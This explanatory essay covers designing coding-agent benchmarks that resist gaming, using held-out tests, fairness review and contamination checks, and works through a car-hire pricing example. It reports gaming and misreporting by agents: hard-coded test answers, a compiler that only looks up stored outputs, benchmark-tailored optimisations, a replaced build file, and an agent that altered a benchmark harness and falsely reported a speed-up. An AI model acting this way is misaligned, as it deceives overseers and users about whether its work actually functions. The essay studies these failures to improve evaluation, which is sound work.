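Code can pass every test its author could see and still not solve the problem. Suppose a car-hire company charges 30 euros a day, plus 5 euros a day for drivers under 25, and takes 10% off the total for hires of seven days or more. A coding agent gets this specification and three visible tests. Two days at age 40 should cost 60 euros, seven days at age 40 should cost 189, and three days at age 22 should cost 105. The agent writes this Python function:

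```python
def hire_price(days, age):
    if days == 7:
        return 189
    if age == 22:
        return 105
    return 30 * days
```

All three tests pass, but the function only checks for two of the test inputs and returns answers copied from the tests. It implements neither the discount nor the surcharge.

A more careful agent might write both rules, but as separate checks. Its function first checks for a long hire and charges 27 euros a day, then checks for a young driver and charges 35. This version works for new values as long as only one rule applies.

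| Test | Correct price | Copied answers | Separate rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days, age 40 (visible) | 189 | 189 | 189 |
| 3 days, age 22 (visible) | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| 10 days, age 40 | 270 | 300 | 270 |
| 10 days, age 22 | 315 | 105 | 270 |

Changing one number exposes the copied answers, but only a test that combines the two rules exposes the second function.

An agent can also write a stub, a function that has the right name but does no work. The cancel button might call a function that returns "Cancelled" but leaves the car booked. The stub will pass a test that checks only the message. A tester can expose it by cancelling a hire and then trying to book the same car for the same day.

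A test can only observe what the code does, so the checks in this section cannot show directly whether the system that wrote it understood the task. Each check changes something that should not trouble a developer who has understood the task, such as the numbers, the order of actions or the names in the code. If the software still works, that is evidence that it can handle the range of changes tested. It is little evidence of how the system arrived at the software, since a system that remembers a complete and correct car-hire program would also pass.

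### Held-out tests that combine features

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests whether programs written by AI agents still work when their features are used together. Each of its 30 tasks asks an agent to write a whole system, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a specification and a set of visible tests, most of which exercise a single feature. Held-out tests then combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test does all three in one query. A reference program for each task passes both sets of tests.

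The benchmark's main measure is the gap between the two pass rates:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}.$$

Nearly all the agents scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, so those scores barely distinguished them, but their held-out scores varied widely. Stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and held-out scores, but none reached zero. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

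In the most extreme example, OpenAI's agent Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own compiler only looked up each program in that table, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search software around the agent discarded that version because it kept whichever one had the highest score on the visible tests.

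Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, agents wrote separate pieces of code that did not work together. One database passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones because its grouping code could not find columns that came from a joined table.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", but that label is too broad. Combining features is harder than handling them one at a time, so an honest but limited programmer would also have a gap. Their follow-up experiment supports this. They added tests of combined features to the visible set, which should help an agent that had only lacked the incentive to make features work together. The database gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the compiler gap grew by 25 points, and the gap barely changed on several other tasks. Even the database improvement was measured on only 11 held-out tests, each worth about 9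 points.

A gap of zero can also be misleading. Some of the compilers did not work at all, so they failed both sets of tests and had no gap. Testers should therefore report both pass rates alongside the difference.

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian et al., 2026) found even larger gaps when coding agents had to build other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. For each of the ten tasks that started from an empty workspace, the coding agent saw two example cases, and the researchers held back six. In eleven runs, the agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the held-out ones. In one of these runs, the coding agent had hard-coded both examples into its program.

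Overfitting does not explain all of the low scores. Across these ten tasks, 58% of the held-out runs that the researchers traced failed a basic validity check, nearly always because the program crashed or ran out of time. A program that handles two examples and crashes on a third may have been written carelessly rather than fitted to the examples.

Wang and colleagues found that removing the visible examples lowered held-out scores on two tasks, with three builds per condition. With no examples, the average score was 0 on PDF translation and 4.2 on making slides. With two examples, the averages were 34.3 and 33.5. Adding two more examples did not help. Testers should therefore leave some examples visible, because systems also learn from them what form their output must take.

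Held-out tests can also miss whole kinds of behaviour. Zhao and colleagues ran their compiler tests on Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as a function call with too many arguments. The compiler's developers had relied on a well-known test suite that contains only valid programs. Tests for the car-hire app would have the same gap if they never tried to book a car for minus two days. Half of the held-out tests (150 of 299) came from the suite the developers had used, so they were not new to this compiler.

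Developers can use the SpecBench design for training by generating specifications and rewarding an agent on hidden tests that combine features. Much of what the agent learned would be useful, because customers combine features too, but it could also learn which combinations the benchmark's designers prefer. Choosing combinations at random makes that harder, since a specification with 20 features has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible triples. Each test must still follow from the specification, or it may reject correct code.

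### Browser tests that ignore how the code is written

Two systems that build the same app will organise their code differently, so a tester can't rely on calling particular functions. Vibe Code Bench avoids this problem by testing only what a user can see and do in a browser. Tran and colleagues wrote 964 workflows, 491 for the 50 public specifications and 473 for the 50 held-out ones, with 10,131 steps in total.

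Browser tests catch stubs only if they check the consequences of an action. In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) describe a shop whose promo-code button displays "Discount applied!" without changing the total. A test that looks for the message will pass this app. A better one reads the total, reloads the page and reads the total again.

On 23 November 2026, Vals AI made the scoring stricter. According to its *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), a workflow now passes only if every step succeeds, whereas 90% used to be enough. A second model also reviews the evidence for each failed check before the failure counts. It does not review passed checks, so it cannot correct those that the browser agent should have failed. Testing costs about two dollars per app.

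On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 83.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 80.9% and Gemini 4 Neon with 80.2%. The best score in Tran and colleagues' paper, from early 2026, was 61.8% under the older rules. The figures are not directly comparable, but all scores fell when Vals AI re-graded existing apps under the new rules, so the best models have probably improved by more than the 22-point difference.

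It is less clear how much of that improvement carries over to other apps. The same process produced the public and held-out specifications, and Spiesberger and colleagues found with MuSR that training on one half of a benchmark can raise scores on the other half.

Passing also doesn't show that features outside the tested workflows work, or that the code is well written. The car-hire app could pass every test while storing passwords as plain text or repeating its pricing rules on twelve pages. The customer would discover the repetition only when prices changed.

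### New inputs of the same kind

Changing the numbers is the easiest way to catch copied answers. The tester needs the correct results for the new inputs, which a trusted reference program can supply. Without one, the tester can still check relations that must always hold. For example, a driver aged 22 should never pay less than a driver aged 40 for the same hire. The function above breaks this rule for a ten-day hire, where it charges the younger driver 105 euros and the older one 300.

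New inputs matter especially in tests of speed, because a program can give correct results and still be fast only on the test's own data. *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 12 slow but correct C programs to speed up. Held-out tests checked that the results were still correct. Some speed-ups were implausibly large, so the researchers examined what the agents had done. One agent had studied how the benchmark ran the program and tailored the code to those conditions. The researchers discarded another result, a 110-fold speed-up, because the agent had replaced a file that the build process was supposed to produce.

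Cui and colleagues propose that a real optimisation should keep a similar benefit when a tester replaces the benchmark's data with equivalent data. They added this requirement to the task descriptions, prohibited specific tricks and repeated the affected runs. On one task, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 had both used a shortcut that synthesised the expected answers. Under the stricter rules, GPT-5.5 made the program 13.1 times faster, while Kimi K2.6 achieved no speed-up. A system's use of a shortcut is therefore poor evidence of what it could have done without one.

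Whether tuning counts as cheating depends on what the software is for. A company that runs the same report every night has good reason to tune its program for that report. The specification should therefore state which inputs the program must handle. In PERFOPT-Bench, only one expert judged the suspicious cases. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the individual speed-ups are rough estimates.

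If developers train on many random inputs to a task, the simplest way to pass them all may be to solve the task. Changing the values is therefore one of the safer checks to publish, provided the inputs cover the whole specification. A random generator that never produces a young driver on a long hire would not catch the second car-hire function.

### Telling the agent about the held-out tests

In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, the programmer Dan Luu describes a 2026 experiment in which an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol spent a month writing a regular-expression engine, software that searches text for patterns. Luu told the agent to do well on a public set of speed tests called rebar and not to overfit to them. The agent reported that its engine was 1.4 times as fast as a leading engine written in Rust. On a different set of tests, the agent's engine was about ten times slower than the Rust engine,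 and some searches took too long to finish.

Luu then told the agent that its work would be judged on a held-out set. After more work, the engine was only about 2.4 times slower on that set, or 4 times slower on the tests that Luu considered important. The original instruction not to overfit had evidently not been enough.

The experiment has no control, because no second agent got the same extra time without the message. It is also a single case, and Luu warns that the numbers are quick estimates. Before publishing, Luu found that the agent had changed how rebar called the engine. With that corrected, the engine was 1.5 times slower than the Rust engine on rebar, although the agent had reported that it was faster. Luu later found a search that returned the number of matches without looking at the text.

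Even so, a customer loses nothing by telling an agent that held-out tests exist. A benchmark designer has a harder choice, because the message may improve the work the benchmark is meant to measure. If ordinary customers don't mention hidden tests, they may get worse results than the benchmark score suggests. Running some tasks with and without the message would show how much it affects the score.

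### Change requests on the system's own work

A change request asks a system to modify software it has already built. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* notes that SWE-bench, which uses a frozen repository, tests only a single point in time. In a longer project, the system has to work with its own earlier decisions. Newer benchmarks such as SWE-WebDevBench and *VibeSWEBench*, by Islam, Ali and colleagues, include change requests.

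Vir and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and the app-building platform Lovable to build the same four apps, then add a feature to each, reorganise it and change a feature. They wrote down the expected behaviour in advance and found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every app and every system.

Some failures appeared only after a change to the app. In a workshop scheduling app, each speaker could occupy only one slot. A later request allowed several speakers to share a slot, and all three systems then dropped the one-slot limit for each speaker. When a task board became a whiteboard, the cards stopped showing whether a task was finished. Four apps are a small sample, but a test that stopped after the first version would have missed these failures.

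For the car-hire app, the tester could ask the system to let customers add a second driver and to apply the surcharge if either driver is under 25. A ten-day hire for drivers aged 40 and 22 should then cost 315 euros. The tester would also rerun all the earlier tests and check that bookings made before the change still exist. Otherwise a system could pass by discarding the old app and writing a new one.

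Vir and colleagues also built a tool that can run some of these repeated checks with few resources. A user writes a rule, such as that clicking "Apply" must change the displayed total, and the tool searches the code for a path that breaks it. The tool found all 30 faults the researchers had planted, while the best language model found 26. But its rules could fully express only 11 of the 23 failures from the first study, so it can't replace running the app.

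Change requests are harder to compare across systems than single tasks, because each system starts from its own code. A system that built a poor first version will struggle with the second request even if it is good at making changes. Testers can measure skill at making changes separately by also giving every system the same starting app. AgentSWE's ten editing tasks start from existing software products, and a task counts as done only if the new feature works and the old ones still do. The best coding agents averaged 31.6 out of 100. In 28 of the 33 runs that delivered a result, some of the new features were missing, incomplete or never called by the rest of the program.

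Developers can train for change requests too, especially predictable ones such as adding a dark mode. A request that affects an unusual rule from the first specification is harder to prepare for. The second-driver request is a good choice because it changes who pays the surcharge, which a standard booking template is unlikely to cover. Passing shows only that this system can extend its own code. To learn whether others can extend it, the tester can give the same app and request to a different system or a human developer.

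### Review against what a maintainer would accept

Software maintainers often reject code that works. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied patches written by AI agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of these patches, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, could not revise their patches in response to comments, so METR does not claim that the result shows a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

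FrontierCode bases its score on this stricter standard, whether a project's maintainer would merge the agent's change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Lu, Pan and colleagues work at Cognition, which develops coding agents and so has an interest in how such agents rank. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines held-out tests with a checklist written by maintainers. The checklist covers correct behaviour, damage to existing features, clean style and the project's own conventions.

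Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the benchmark, the highest score in its comparison. The model scored 83.5% on Vibe Code Bench, but the two benchmarks set different tasks, so the difference does not measure how much stricter maintainers are.

Reading the code cannot replace running it. Wang and colleagues had a language model review the source code of the agents built from scratch. With the weakest coding agent excluded, programs that scored zero on held-out cases averaged 44.2 for their code, and the others averaged 45.8, so the reviewer rated broken programs about as highly as working ones. In one editing task, the delivered program ran without errors and reported that its work was complete, but left four of its five kinds of output empty.

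Expert review is expensive, and maintainers may disagree about style. Having a language model apply a checklist is cheaper, but developers can train their systems against it. The systems may then learn to produce tidy comments and impressive-looking tests without better designs. Evaluators can guard against this by keeping the checklist private and having people review a sample of the changes that passed. For an app-building platform, whose customers may not read code, a reviewer could ask whether another developer could take over the app.

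### Rewritten code and unfamiliar languages

A system that repairs a well-known program may remember the fix. One defence is to rewrite the program so that it looks different but does the same thing. *Narrowing the Complexity Gap in the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Chen, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) presents GeneBench, a tool that automates this with 22 kinds of change, such as renaming variables and moving calculations into new functions. When four programming benchmarks were rewritten this way, the scores of 13 models fell by 35.2% on average.

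That drop does not measure memorisation alone, because GeneBench makes programs more complicated. In one example, it added parallel threads and a statistical test whose result the program never used, making the program 20 times as complex by the researchers' measure. A developer who had never seen the original would struggle with that version too. *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, which renamed parts of SWE-bench repositories, tests memory better because its changes did not lower the score on tasks from after the model's release.

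Fine-tuning on transformed programs seems to reduce the effect of GeneBench. The performance of models fine-tuned this way fell by only 17% on average on other transformations. A designer who uses rewritten code should therefore keep some kinds of rewriting private, and apply the same changes to newly written programs to measure how much difficulty they add.

The method also works with change requests. After a platform has built the car-hire app, the tester can rename its functions automatically, confirm that the app still works and then request the second-driver change. A platform that relies on its memory of the first version instead of reading the current code will call functions that no longer exist.

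Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 programming problems for *EsoLang-Bench* and asked models to solve them in five deliberately strange languages. For example, Brainfuck has only eight commands, and Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. GitHub has at least 340 times as many projects labelled Python as projects labelled with any one of these languages, so models have probably seen little such code. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of the strange languages.

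Sharma and Chopra interpret the difference as a failure to generalise beyond familiar languages. But the unfamiliar languages are also awkward by design, and the models in this experiment had few of the tools that programmers use. At most, they could revise a program five times after seeing its output.

In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave six agents similar problems in four of the languages and let them edit files and run programs. GPT-5.4 had solved at most 6.2% of the Brainfuck problems without these tools. With them, it solved 98.8% and averaged 99.7% across the four languages, according to Vaughan (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%.

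The strongest agents often avoided writing the strange languages directly. For Brainfuck, they wrote Python programs that generated the code, then tested and corrected those programs. *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the six agents' scores had a standard deviation of 36.0 points, compared with 2.9 on SWE-bench Verified. The test therefore still separated the agents well, even though the best had nearly reached the maximum score.

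Whether writing a generator counts as understanding Brainfuck depends on what the tester wants to know. An agent has to know what each command does to write a generator that works, and a human programmer would probably choose the same method. A working generator is therefore good evidence that the agent can learn to use an unfamiliar language, but weaker evidence that the model could follow a long Brainfuck program unaided. Testing that would mean taking the tools away, which would make the result a poorer guide to how the agent performs at work.

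Sharma and Chopra argue that developers have little reason to train on languages with no commercial use, but a prominent leaderboard could give them a reason. Interpreters for these languages are freely available, so a developer could generate and check any number of practice problems. A benchmark designer can respond by inventing a new language for each round, though someone then has to write and test its interpreter.

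For app-building platforms, an invented payment service would be more realistic than an invented language. The tester writes two pages of documentation for it and asks the platform to use the service in the car-hire app. The service might require amounts in whole cents and a separate confirmation before it takes the money. A platform can meet both requirements by following the documentation, but it will probably fail at the first payment if it reuses its standard checkout code.

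## Making sure hidden checks are fair

A hidden check can also fail a correct app. Under the car-hire specification, a seven-day hire at age 22 costs 220.50 euros, which is seven days at 35 euros less 10%. Suppose the tester's program rounds up to whole euros, so the hidden test requires 221. The specification doesn't mention rounding, so a developer who follows it exactly will fail. A system that saw the test in training may return 221 and pass.

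Unfair checks can also hide real differences between systems. In *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?*, a talk on behalf of the data company Surge, Heiner (2026) describes an office task whose check accepts only one phone number format. The models Haiku and Fable both score 20% on it. Heiner says Fable does the task correctly 80% of the time but loses credit for its formatting, while Haiku makes real mistakes.

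### What a check may require

| Kind of requirement | Car-hire example | May a check score it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | Hires of seven days or more get 10% off. | Yes. |
| Stated but easy to overlook | A sentence about opening hours adds that a car returned after six counts as one more day. | Yes, if the sentence has only one reasonable meaning. |
| Inferable from context | Two customers cannot hire the same car for the same day. | Yes, if the tester can name the norm or the existing behaviour it follows from. |
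| Not inferable | Prices are in whole euros. | No. |

Canary requirements belong in the second or third row. The hard cases lie between the third and fourth rows, and *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) offers a useful way to decide them. A test is too strict if any competent developer who has read the specification, but has seen neither the tests nor the original solution, could reasonably write a correct solution that fails it. This holds even if most developers would happen to make the choice the test requires. A developer could reasonably charge 220.50 euros, so the rounding test is too strict. The double-booking check can stay because it isn't reasonable to let two customers book one car.

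### Why OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench takes its tests from the code change that originally fixed each bug. Developers wrote those tests to confirm their own fixes, and some of the tests reject other correct fixes. In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove tasks with such tests. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many tests rejected correct solutions, and models had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training.

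The evidence about the tests came from an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. In 35.5%, the tests enforced details of one implementation, and in 18.8% they checked behaviour that the description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had other faults.

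In one task, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code had to start reading type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the bug report, so a working fix that used another name failed. Another task described one fault in a function of the mathematics library SymPy, but its tests covered three, because the original code change had fixed all three.

OpenAI picked these 138 tasks because a model struggled with them, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, a system that failed the 82 faulty ones and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which left little room for honest improvement.

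OpenAI looked for contamination by using GPT-5 to probe three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini reproduced the exact pattern that the fix used to validate user names. Contamination and overstrict tests make each other worse, because a model that has memorized a fix has also memorized the arbitrary names and values that an overstrict test requires. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

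### The same faults in SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. Its tasks are longer, and each comes with written requirements as well as a problem description. Frontier models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited those tasks too and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter picked out 286 suspect tasks. AI agents investigated each one in its repository, and a researcher made the final judgement. This pipeline classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each suspect task, and this human review classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. The faults were mainly of four types:

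- **Overly strict tests** enforce details of an implementation that the request doesn't specify.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and a developer could not reasonably infer.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work can pass.
- **Misleading prompts** point the system toward the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

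In one misleading prompt, the examples showed a table of contents line that began with one space. The hidden tests required two spaces, so every system that copied the examples failed.

The engineers reported low coverage in 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice the pipeline's 4.1%. Both reviews included only the suspect tasks, so they would have missed any faults in the other 445 tasks.

### Scoring how far tests go beyond the request

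Aggarwal and Hu rate each task from 1 to 4. At 1, the tests check what the specification describes, almost word for word. At 2, they add only requirements a careful reader would infer. At 3, they accept only one of several valid choices, such as one exact wording of an error message. At 4, they check how the developer wrote the fix, for example by calling a private function.

Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read only the specification and the tests, and the study flags a task when both score it 3 or higher. In a validation set, this rule flagged 89% of the tasks that human audits had found too strict and 4% of those known to be fine. The validation set contained only clear cases, so the error rate on borderline tasks is unknown.

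The judges flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. On Verified, the 30 best public submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others. Flagged tasks also tend to be harder, but the gap was more than 50 percentage points at every level of difficulty.

A low pass rate doesn't prove that the failed patches were correct, so Aggarwal and Hu also regraded them. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened any requirements in the flagged tests that went beyond the specification. The loosened tests still had to reject the unrepaired code and accept the original fix. Of the 2,186 patches that had failed, 61% passed the loosened tests. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% passed.

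One issue was a request for the code checker Pylint to move its data to the standard folder for such files. The tests required the cache folder instead, and all 30 submissions failed them but passed the looser test. That test would also accept a temporary folder, which the issue doesn't support, so the 61% probably includes some wrong patches. If every patch in the 61% were correct, each submission would gain between 33 and 60 tasks out of 500, and 28 of the 30 would change rank.

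Estimates of how many tasks are faulty depend heavily on which faults the reviewers count. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to audit 168 benchmarks and found major faults in 25.7% of all tasks but only 14.1% of coding tasks. By contrast, in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public Pro tasks, or 66%. The main fault was missing requirements in the request for 141 of these tasks, and the grading software or test environment for 247. Comparing the request with the tests may not reveal faults in the software or environment.

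### When success on an unfair check is suspicious

When a hidden check depends on a detail missing from the request, a system has to guess the detail, infer it from somewhere else or remember it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

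Suppose a benchmark contains 20 such details, and solvers who can't have seen the tests get each one right a tenth of the time, or two on average. If the guesses are independent, a system with no inside knowledge would get eight or more right only about 4 times in 10,000. A system that gets that many right has probably seen the tests or the original solution.

The one-in-ten rate has to come from real solvers, because a detail can look arbitrary and still be what most programmers would choose. In the validation set, Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged four tasks that nearly all the top submissions had passed, including one that required a list in a fixed order. Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models for the missing detail twice, first with only the issue and then with the repository as well. A model that supplies it only when it can read the repository has probably inferred it from the code.

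A contaminated system can still fail some unfair tests. The submission that gained the most from the looser tests, which added 60 tasks to its score, also used GPT-5.2. A tester who finds an unfair check can therefore remove it from the score but keep its results as evidence about leaks.

### A review procedure

Before any system takes the test, the tester writes next to each check the sentence or norm that justifies it. The sentences about the surcharge and the discount justify the check on a ten-day hire at age 22. The norm that only one customer can have a car at a time justifies the double-booking check. Nothing justifies the rounding check, so the tester removes it or adds a sentence about whole euros to the request. Dan and colleagues used a similar rule that the request must state any new behaviour that a hidden test checks, but not how the original patch produces it.

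AI agents can help find missing links, but their own checks need review. In *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), four coding agents wrote checks for 291 requirements. Each agent saw the requirement, the repository and a reference solution. The checks had to accept several correct programs and reject a faulty one. The best agent wrote checks that did both for 63% of the requirements. For 15% to 27% of the requirements, the checks rejected a program that the requirement allowed, mostly because the agents had copied choices specific to the reference solution.

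In another experiment, Zhong and colleagues gave the agents the faulty program as their reference for 100 of the requirements. The resulting checks rejected the correct program on 12% to 41% of those requirements. A tester can guard against this by keeping two or three correct solutions that work differently and requiring every check, including any added later to close a loophole, to accept them all. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, uses a second agent to compare each new test with the task instruction before keeping it.

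Next, people who have seen neither the checks nor the reference solution build the software from the request alone. Dan and colleagues had one engineer do this for each reworded task and kept the new wording only if the result passed the hidden tests. One solver can easily miss an unfair check, though. If a check rejects a share $q$ of reasonable solutions, the chance that $n$ independent solvers all pass is $(1-q)^n$. With $q = 0.3$, a single solver passes 70% of the time, while five solvers all pass only 17% of the time. Whole apps take longer to build than patches, so a tester may have time for five solvers only on the most doubtful checks.

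Some faults appear only when capable systems take the test. Dan and colleagues ran four combinations of model and harness on every task, and a language model judged whether the system or the task was to blame for each failure. This turned up 39 doubtful tasks that an earlier reading of the requests and tests had missed. In one, the request said to fall back on a folder's name, so two of the systems reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". In a similar review of apps, the reviewer should not know which platform built each app. If a failed app was reasonable, the tester corrects the check and regrades every platform, including those that passed before.

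The tester can then loosen the check, reword the request or remove the task. Loosening the check makes sense when it tests a detail the customer wouldn't care about, such as the format of a phone number. If the customer does care, the request should state the detail. Dan and colleagues never changed a test to fit a request. When a test itself was faulty, they usually dropped the task, and 642 of the 731 tasks remain. The tester should publish a dated record of any change with the results.

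Rewording a request can have a large effect. None of the five systems had solved the task before, but all of them did once the request said to remove ".app". On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, and the weakest of 11 systems scored 87.2%. Part of the rise came from repairs to the grading software. The repositories and their fixes are also public, so the models may remember some of the answers.

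### Letting the system ask

A human developer who gets a vague request can ask about it. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets the AI system do the same in a test with 480 software projects in 12 programming languages. For each project, the researchers cut a full list of requirements, averaging about 6,800 tokens, down to a vague request of about 276. The system may ask up to 16 questions. A language model plays the customer, but it can only return answers that the researchers prepared, with up to three details per reply. A typical request hides slightly more than 20 details, so 16 well-chosen questions are enough to recover them all.

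The best system, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 38.2% of the test cases and uncovered 69.6% of the hidden constraints. GPT-5.5 uncovered more constraints, 73.7%, but passed slightly fewer cases, 37.2%. On a subset of 50 smaller projects, the researchers varied the number of questions that GLM-5.1 could ask. It passed 22.9% of the cases with 8 questions, 37.4% with 16 and 34.4% with 24, although it uncovered the most constraints with 24. When they placed ready-to-run examples in its workspace, its score rose from 37.4% to 61.8%, even though it could have obtained the same examples by asking. A low score on this test may therefore have little to do with the questions a system asks, so testers should separately report the share of constraints it uncovers.

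This design makes it fair to score arbitrary details such as rounding, provided a sensible question gets an answer. In Peng and colleagues' main experiment, between 20% and 29% of questions matched no prepared answer and got a standard fallback reply. Many of these may have been irrelevant, but if a system asks whether to round prices and gets only the fallback reply, the rounding check is still unfair. Testers should therefore read the unanswered questions and drop any checks they concern. The record of questions can also help reveal contamination, since a system that never asks about an arbitrary detail but gets it right has either guessed or remembered it.

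### Norms that nobody states

Some evaluators think a benchmark should leave obvious requirements unstated. In *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?*, jonathanpgabor asked GPT-5 mini for a minimal version of the version-control program Git. The result could change files outside the project's folder, which is dangerous, but the request hadn't prohibited it. A stronger model, GPT-5.2-Codex, made the same mistake in 75% of runs. A fairness reviewer would add the prohibition to the request, but if testers do this for every danger, the test measures how well a system follows instructions, not whether it can spot the dangers itself.

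This objection is right about what customers need. Someone who can't program won't know to ask for protection against a malicious file, and leaving it out does the same harm whether or not the request mentioned it. A commenter on the post replied that a sensible developer might leave this protection out of a first prototype. The request should therefore at least make clear whether real customers will use the software.

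In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested unstated security requirements on a larger scale. They turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 programming tasks whose specifications never mention security. Hidden tests check whether the code works and whether a known attack succeeds against it. Six models wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%.

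The researchers then repeated the test on four of the models with one added sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. For three of them, the share of working and secure code rose by 15.6 to 21.5 percentage points, with the largest rise in GPT-5.6 Sol, from 24.7% to 46.2%. These three models could have prevented many of the attacks but didn't until asked, and a test that always mentioned security would not have revealed this.

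Not every security rule is obvious, however. The share of attempts that were both working and secure ranged from 34.3% for memory errors to 0.7% for information exposure, where the reminder hardly helped. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models don't account for how people will use and attack the software. But sometimes only an app's owner can decide which information it may reveal, and then even an expert couldn't infer the rule. Having independent developers work from the same specifications could show which of these rules can be inferred.

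A security check is easier to defend if it prohibits a result without prescribing a method. Each security test in *DualGauge* (2025) specifies an attack and an outcome that the attack must not achieve. For the car-hire app, the tester could log in as one customer, change the booking number in the web address and fail the app if another customer's details appear, so any effective protection would pass. The benchmark's public rules can state that customers must not see each other's bookings, while the individual requests omit this requirement. Platform makers may then build this protection into every app with customer accounts, which would also benefit their real customers.

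## Keeping answers out of reach and catching systems that find them

A fair hidden check still gives a misleading result if the system has seen the answer. For the car-hire app, the answers include the expected prices, a reference program and the workflows that a browser agent clicks through. They can leak before the test, when they end up in a developer's training data, or during it, when the system being tested finds them.

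### Canary strings

A canary string is a long random string that a benchmark's makers put in every file containing tasks or answers. A developer who collects training text from the web searches for the string and discards every document that contains it. After training, anyone can ask the model for the string. A model has practically no chance of guessing it, so one that produces it must have trained on text that contained it.

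BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced canary strings to AI benchmarks in 2022. According to the blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, many later benchmarks included BIG-bench's string in their own so that developers who filtered out text containing it would remove those benchmarks too.

The second step depends entirely on the developer, and models from several developers have reproduced the string. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the base version of GPT-4 did so. The GPT-4 base model also recalled large portions of the code for at least four of 19 BIG-bench tasks. More recently, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 also reproduced the string.

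Google chose to filter for the text of benchmark questions rather than for canary strings. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* objects that this misses benchmarks Google didn't think of, as well as online discussions of the answers. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google's method is stronger because it also catches copies that lack the string, but would prefer to use both. Using both seems right, since each method catches documents the other misses and searching for a string takes little compute. Neither would catch most of the reworded duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found.

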